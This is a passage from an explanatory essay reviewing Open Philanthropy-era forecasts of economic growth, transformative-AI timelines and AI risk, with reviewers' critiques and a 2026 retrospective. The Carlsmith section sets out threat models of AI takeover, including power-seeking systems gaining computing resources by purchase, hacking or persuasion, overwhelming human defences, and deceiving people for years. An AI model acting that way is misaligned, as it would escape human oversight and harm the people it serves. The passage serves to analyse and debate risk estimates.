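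Korinek's argument weakens both Roodman's forecast and the case for confidently expecting 2% or 3% growth until 2100. That suited Davidson's purpose, since he mainly wanted to know whether economics ruled out explosive growth.

### Does steady growth need finely tuned assumptions?

Roodman and Davidson both argued that economic theory has more trouble explaining constant growth than accelerating growth. Economists often write the growth rate of technology as

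growth rate of technology = A^(φ−1) × X,

where A is the level of technology, X is the amount of research, and φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. With X constant, growth is steady only if φ is exactly 1. Slightly below 1, growth fades towards zero, and slightly above 1, it heads towards infinity. Economists call such a requirement a knife-edge condition.

Growiec, one of Davidson's reviewers, specializes in this problem. Davidson's report cites his 2007 proof that a wide class of models can produce constant growth only under a knife-edge condition. In *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities* (2010), Growiec showed that requiring growth to follow any particular regular pattern, not just an exponential one, imposes at least one such condition.

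Korinek was less impressed by the argument. He wrote that any theory that makes predictions, including Newtonian physics, has to impose strict conditions, and that these should be judged by whether they are plausible and fit the evidence.

Davidson considered two ways growth might stay constant. One is for the number of researchers to grow steadily. If φ is below 1 and research grows at a rate n, technology eventually grows at n/(1−φ). Davidson cites an American estimate of −2.1 for φ, which means that research growing at 4% a year would produce technology growth of about 1.3% a year. Davidson was about 75% confident that population growth is the ultimate reason for the recent steady growth in income per person. But this explanation replaces one special condition with another, constant population growth, and the United Nations expects population growth to slow sharply this century.

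Alternatively, markets may keep growth steady. In a 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto, new firms spread research more thinly whenever growth would otherwise speed up. Davidson thought the model had some odd implications, including that output would become infinite if a government banned new firms, but it slightly raised his estimate of the chance of constant growth.

The knife-edge argument therefore gives little direct support to Roodman's forecast. Davidson thought growth was more likely to slow down than accelerate without major advances in AI. A later post, *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, questions the theory behind that view too. It warns that people in the effective altruism community, including Davidson, may have relied too heavily on models in which steady growth needs ever more researchers. Research on each product may get harder while entrepreneurs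 keep moving to new products that are easier to improve.

Growiec and another reviewer, Trammell, had also published work on what AI would change. In a 2020 model by Growiec, machines take over physical work and then mental work, and growth rises greatly, but output never becomes infinite. Davidson used this and similar models to answer the objection that theories of explosive growth always predict something impossible. He credited Trammell and Korinek with noticing that in a leading model of automation, by Aghion and colleagues, adding a new kind of task can only reduce output. This makes the model a poor guide to an economy in which AI creates new kinds of work.

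### Davidson's tests of the model

Davidson found that GWP had grown more slowly since 1960 than Roodman's model implied, and that income per person in the leading economies had done so since 1900. Even when fitted to GWP data up to 2019, the model put growth in 2020 at 7.1%, compared with an actual average of about 3.5% over the previous twenty years.

This error has a large effect on the forecast. Without the random term, Roodman's equation puts infinite output 1/(B × g) years away, where g is the current growth rate. At 7.1% growth, that is about 26 years, which gives almost exactly his date of 2047. At 3.5% it is 52 years, and at 2%, roughly the recent rate in the leading economies, it is 91 years.

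Davidson also refitted the model using only data from 1000 CE onwards, which moved the median date for explosive growth from 2043 to 2091. Using only data from 1800 onwards moved it to 2213. The shorter the series, the more the slowdown since 1950 affects the result. These later dates are not necessarily better forecasts, because leaving out old data discards information. But the 2043 date depends heavily on the older data, which Garfinkel trusted least.

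Davidson then built an alternative model that starts from actual recent growth and lets it rise in line with the historical pattern. Its median date was 2093, although in his overview of the report he gives the delay as only about 40 years. Based on the historical record alone, he gave this model more weight than Roodman's.

His more basic reason for not using Roodman's date was that the model could not predict when AI would be able to replace workers. The loop between people and ideas had ended around 1880, and the model would apply again only once such AI existed. Korinek agreed when Open Philanthropy asked him. So the date of 2043 does not independently support Cotra's forecast of transformative AI by about 2050.

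### From labour to all accumulable inputs

Korinek advised asking about all accumulable inputs in response to the draft's focus on labour. He thought that describing AI as labour might be a stretch, and that growth could also speed up if labour became less important and capital, which people can already accumulate, became more important.

When Davidson adopted this framing, he also clarified which inputs each model explains and which it takes as given. The change made his argument less dependent on the disputed history, because explosive growth in the published report no longer requires a repeat of the old population loop. Many standard models of modern growth produce it if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour rises above 1, so that some quantity of machines, perhaps a very large one, could do the work of any person.

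Following the new framing, Korinek proposed watching whether the economy was moving closer to increasing returns on accumulable inputs, but saw no clear sign of this in the data. Davidson cites seven tests by the economist William Nordhaus of whether information technology was leading the American economy towards explosive growth. Five suggested that it was not, and the other two pointed to explosive growth around 2100. These results made Davidson more doubtful about explosive growth before 2040 but hardly changed his view of 2050 to 2100. Nordhaus's data ended in 2014, well before the current generation of AI systems.

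## Reviews of the estimates of when AI will arrive and how dangerous it is

Growth trends could not show when AI would be able to replace workers. Open Philanthropy's estimates of when AI would arrive came from Cotra's biological anchors and Davidson's semi-informative priors, and its estimate of the danger came from Carlsmith's six-step argument. Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith had no record of similar events to count, so each had to turn uncertain arguments into a probability. Much of the criticism was about how they did this.

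### Cotra's anchors: average or multiply?

Cotra's estimate of the computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI) started from an earlier report by Carlsmith on the human brain. *Biological anchors* (2022), Scott Alexander's explanation of her method, gives Carlsmith's range for the brain as 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. At 10^15, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first thirty years. Cotra's lifetime anchor assumes that training TAI takes roughly that many operations. Her evolution anchor instead uses the total computation in the brains of all our ancestors since the first animals with neurons, about 10^41 operations.

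Most of the other anchors fall in between. Three assume a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain, but they differ in how long the network must act before it gets feedback on its performance (a short, medium or long "horizon"). A genome anchor bases the number of adjustable values in the network on the size of the human genome.

Each anchor gave a range of possible totals, and Cotra combined the ranges in a weighted average. She gave 30% of the weight to the medium-horizon anchor, 20% to the short-horizon, 15% to the long-horizon, 10% each to the genome and evolution anchors, and 5% to the lifetime anchor. She reserved the last 10% for the possibility that none of them held.

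Her public folder of reviews includes one by Roodman from April 2020. He called the averaging pragmatic and humble, but thought it discarded information. In his view, all the anchors measured one quantity, the computation that TAI needs, and several uncertain measurements of one quantity should be combined by multiplying their probability distributions and rescaling the result to sum to one. Multiplying favours values consistent with every measurement, while averaging keeps any value consistent with even one.

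Suppose the estimate of training compute is 10^30 operations under one anchor and 10^36 under another. Each estimate is the center of a normal distribution over the exponent, with a standard deviation of 2, and the two distributions get equal weight.

| | Averaged | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Two peaks, near 30 and 36 | One peak, at 33 |
| Mean exponent | 33 | 33 |
| Standard deviation | 3.6 | 1.4 |
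| Chance that 10^30 operations are enough | 25% | 2% |
| Chance that the answer is between 10^32 and 10^34 | 14% | 52% |

The two methods give the same mean but very different probabilities that TAI needs relatively little computation, and so that it comes early. Multiplying puts most of the probability in a region that is unlikely under either anchor. Roodman found this weird but defensible, since the middle is the least unlikely answer if both measurements are valid.

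He wanted Cotra to ask what could explain the disagreement between the anchors rather than apply the formula mechanically, and he proposed a single model with two levels of training. At the lower level, one network learns, as an animal does while it grows up. At the upper level, researchers search for a better design, as evolution did, and each step of the search requires training a network. For instance, if one training run took 10^26 operations and researchers needed 10,000 runs to find a good design, the total would be 10^30 operations. The lifetime and evolution anchors would then describe different parts of one process.

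Readers who discussed the review in an online forum mostly sided with Cotra, though some suspected they were missing something. They saw the anchors as rival hypotheses about what the first TAI will look like. A short-horizon network and a long-horizon network cannot both be the first, so the two anchors need not agree. One reader added that Cotra had not meant every anchor as a best guess. She could have lowered the evolution figure to account for engineers searching more efficiently than evolution does, but she left it as a soft upper bound.

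The readers were right about the arithmetic. Multiplying distributions favors the values between them, which is a mistake when the distributions represent alternatives and only one can be correct. Multiplying also assumes that the measurements have independent errors, but several of Cotra's anchors rely on the same estimate of the brain's computation. However, the forum replies did not address Roodman's two-level model, which does not depend on multiplying.

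### Davidson's prior and its critics

Davidson's semi-informative prior treats each year of AI research as a trial that could have produced human-level AI. The chance of success in the next year is

1 / (N + n/s),

where 1/N is the chance for the very first year, n is the number of failed years since then, and s sets how little each failure counts. Davidson preferred an N of about 300 and an s of 1. After 64 failures, from 1957 to 2020, the chance for the next year is 1 in 364, and the chance of success by the end of 2036 is about 4%.

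With an N of 2, the formula becomes Laplace's rule of succession, a classic way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. It gives a 20% chance of success by 2036. But applied in 1956, when the field was founded, it would have given a 50% chance of success within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson set the first-year chance much lower, partly because inventions that transform society are rare.

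*Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, his summary of the work, explains how the estimate rose from 4% to 8%. The number of AI researchers was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4% in a typical field, so he counted more than one trial per year. Counting growth in computing power raised the estimate further, to 15%. His final 8% is a weighted average of these approaches, with some weight on human-level AI being impossible. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

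Like Cotra, Davidson averaged rival models, but he adjusted their weights to fit the evidence. He illustrates this with a button that has an 80% chance of making a popping sound if a hidden coin landed heads, and a 1% chance if it landed tails. Before the first press, the chance of a pop is 40.5%. If the button stays silent, the chance that the coin landed heads falls to about 17%, and the chance of a pop on the next press falls to about 14%. In the same way, models that had given a high probability to human-level AI by 2020 lost weight.

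Hájek and Strasser reviewed the full report jointly, and Hanson and Halpern each reviewed it separately. Ben Garfinkel, Carl Shulman, Philip Trammell and Max Daniel reviewed earlier drafts in depth. Hanson's complaint in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) was partly about presentation. He wrote that the abstract and introduction of an ideal mathematical paper make the assumptions clear, while in other papers the reader has to dig for them.

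Hájek and Strasser's review led Davidson to defend the assumption that every trial has the same unknown chance of success. He accepted that nobody could have produced human-level AI in 1957, because research builds on earlier research, but argued that this hardly affected the forecast for 2036. He had tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After a few decades, these models gave yearly probabilities within a factor of two of his, because someone who does not know how many steps are left has to allow that it might be only one.

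That defence holds only if little is known about the remaining steps. In another test, Davidson assumed that three independent steps were still unsolved after sixty years of attempts, and the chance of success by 2036 fell below 1%. A critic who could name three such steps would have had good reason to reject the 8% estimate.

Critics also complained that Davidson's numbers were too precise and that he relied on a single probability measure. Halpern, the computer scientist, argued that a single probability doesn't show how much someone knows, since a person who knows a coin is fair and a person who knows nothing about it might both give heads a probability of ½. He preferred a set of probability measures, each weighted by how much confidence it deserves. He also worried about "unknown unknowns", and gave the examples that a government could turn against AI research or that one country could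 attack another to stop it from getting human-level AI first. He guessed that ten smart people would think of more factors, and asked whether Davidson would bet large sums on his range.

Halpern argued more broadly that the probability mattered only as a guide to decisions. He favoured choosing the action that minimises weighted regret, rather than following the usual rule of choosing the one with the highest expected value. Regret is the gap between what an action achieves and what the best action would have achieved.

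Davidson replied that he had wanted to begin with the simplest analysis, and that comparing decision rules would require a much larger project that modelled specific actions and their payoffs. He did work through a small example:

| | Human-level AI is near | Human-level AI is far away |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in AI safety | 3 | 0 |
| Do not invest | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that, of five equally weighted probability measures, one puts human-level AI near and four put it far away. The expected value of investing is 3/5, against 1 for not investing, so the usual rule favors not investing. Halpern's rule chooses the option with the smallest worst-case regret. That regret is 1 for investing and 2 for not investing, so his rule favors investing. In this example, giving up the single probability strengthens the case for preparing, so Halpern's objection to Davidson's number was not an argument for worrying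 less about AI.

In a later forum dispute, a critic described the reviews of Davidson's two reports as strongly negative. Davidson agreed that two reviewers of the growth report gave much lower odds of explosive growth than he did. But he said the quotations from Halpern and from Hájek and Strasser were about precision and method, not about whether 8% was too high or too low. He also noted that the critic had left out praise from Halpern, who had called the AI timelines report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when human-level AI would arrive.

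Davidson was right about what the quotations meant. Halpern even wrote that Davidson's estimate was probably as reasonable as any other for anyone who wanted a single one. But he also wrote that he "wouldn't bet money on the conclusions" and had very little confidence in any of the numbers. Although Halpern respected the work, this was a serious criticism for a foundation that wanted a number to guide its spending.

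### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith got his 5% by multiplying the conditional probabilities of his six steps, which gives the chance that all six happen. Roodman also multiplies, but to combine several measurements of one quantity. Carlsmith's calculation is valid provided each probability takes full account of the steps before it.

The named reviewers of Carlsmith's report were Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ben Levinstein, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda, Nate Soares, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. A software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist reviewed it anonymously. Carlsmith added Lifland's review in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023. In October 2023 he added forecasts from 21 "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. The forecasting company Good Judgment had recruited them with money from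 Open Philanthropy.

Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the risk at 77% or more. To reach 77% in six steps, the steps must average about 96% each, while Carlsmith's average about 61%. A gap that wide suggests that the two disagree about the problem as a whole, not just about one or two of the steps.

Yudkowsky, who founded the same institute, attacks the method behind the 5% estimate, which he calls a blatant "Multiple Stage Fallacy" in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. He argues that a forecaster can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages and giving each one a moderate probability. People find it hard to imagine that all the earlier stages have happened, so they set the later probabilities too low. Carlsmith's fifth step, for example, assumes that AI systems have already sought power and done a trillion dollars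 of damage. In such a world, efforts to make AI safe have already failed badly, which is a reason to expect them to fail again.

The same method can make survival look unlikely. If avoiding catastrophe required six things to go right, each with a probability of 80%, the chance of avoiding it would be 26%. This example shows how much an estimate can depend on which outcome the forecaster divides into steps, but it does not show that Carlsmith's numbers were wrong. The superforecasters' survey included an extra question about this problem.

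Aschenbrenner thought the risk was much lower than Carlsmith did. He gave only a 25% chance that the kind of AI Carlsmith had in mind would be feasible by 2070, because he expected long-range planning to be much harder than human-level language. He also cut Carlsmith's 95% for the last step by at least half. If Carlsmith's other figures are kept, these two changes reduce the total from 5% to about 1%. But Aschenbrenner's main disagreement was about the fifth step, whether people could stop dangerous systems once they had started to do damage.

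He saw human society as a collection of badly behaved agents that keep each other in check. His example was China, which has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and a huge military, and probably seeks power, yet has not taken over the world. Dangerous AI would likewise face rival AI systems and specialised defences. It would also need large amounts of computing hardware, which a navy could intercept or missiles could destroy.

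Carlsmith replied that competition among the powerful does not necessarily protect everyone else. Humans compete with one another and no single human rules the world, but chimpanzees have almost no say in what happens to them. He imagined several AI systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. They might hold each other in check while leaving humans unable to compete with any of them. This would not require the systems to conspire, because if nobody knew how to make them safe, everyone who built one would build an unsafe one.

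He noted that training a system takes far more computation than running it. A trained system might also buy the computers it needed, hack into them, or persuade people to give it access. Specialised defences would help greatly if they worked, but he saw no reason to be confident that they would keep up with systems able to plan.

Aschenbrenner also thought governments would be quick to shut down dangerous AI, because they already tend to be too cautious about new technology. In 2021, for example, officials paused a Covid vaccine over extremely rare side effects. Carlsmith agreed that this caution helped somewhat, but cited research that makes viruses more dangerous as a counterexample.

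On the last step, Aschenbrenner argued that people would fight hard against AI with terrible goals and would probably win, so the systems that did take over would tend to be only slightly misaligned, such as one that maximised GDP but neglected opera. He also thought AI might develop better values than humans have, since even a process as crude as evolution produced human morality.

Carlsmith expected that in most cases where humans lost control, they would have wanted to stop it but been unable to. He also doubted that a system trained to maximise clicks would come to share human values, however intelligent it was. Even maximising GDP would probably break the link between GDP and human welfare.

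Much of Aschenbrenner's optimism about the last step depends on his optimism about the fifth, because his main reason for thinking that a takeover would be mild assumes that people can easily stop dangerous AI. His two low probabilities are therefore not independent evidence for a low total. He acknowledged that research on whether AI systems could deceive people for years, or improve very suddenly, might change his estimate substantially.

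Carlsmith later moved in the other direction. In May 2022 he raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

### How the timing forecasts look in 2026

In 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040. In February 2026, the newsletter Astral Codex Ten said her original forecast no longer seemed plausible, since most of the dates under discussion now ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. But it credited her with predicting the AI boom and recognising that more computation would produce much better systems. It also said that events had mostly proved her right where her contemporaries had challenged her assumptions.

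The weak point was Cotra's estimate of how quickly algorithms would improve. It came mainly from one paper, and she had said she was least certain about this area. The retrospective material also criticises how she compared algorithms with the brain. She had looked at how well human inventions match nature, comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, for example. Most of those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they revealed little about the algorithms of 2020.

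A commenter in *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* suggests that social pressure may have largely settled the conclusion in advance, so that a better estimate for algorithms would have led Cotra to adjust something else. The commenter suspects the same of Carlsmith's 5% estimate, but doesn't accuse either of them of deliberate deception. Both later revised their numbers, which is consistent with this explanation but also with their responding to new evidence.

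In the discussion that Yudkowsky started, a defender of Cotra's report said another reason her dates were too late was that she had left out the help AI would give to AI research before it became transformative. A later report by Davidson on how quickly AI might advance included this effect. The defender still considered Cotra's approach the least bad way to forecast AI. In a January 2023 comparison, Epoch AI had also rated her model the most compelling of those that look at the details of AI development, and a model by Davidson the best of those that do not.

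Events have not tested Davidson's forecast in the same way. His median date was later than 2100, as Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) notes, but his method deliberately ignored how capable AI systems had become. The progress since 2021 is the kind of evidence he meant readers to add themselves. Without it, his estimate changes mainly as attempts to build human-level AI keep failing. If nobody has succeeded by the end of 2028, his 8% probability of human-level AI by 2036 falls by about half.
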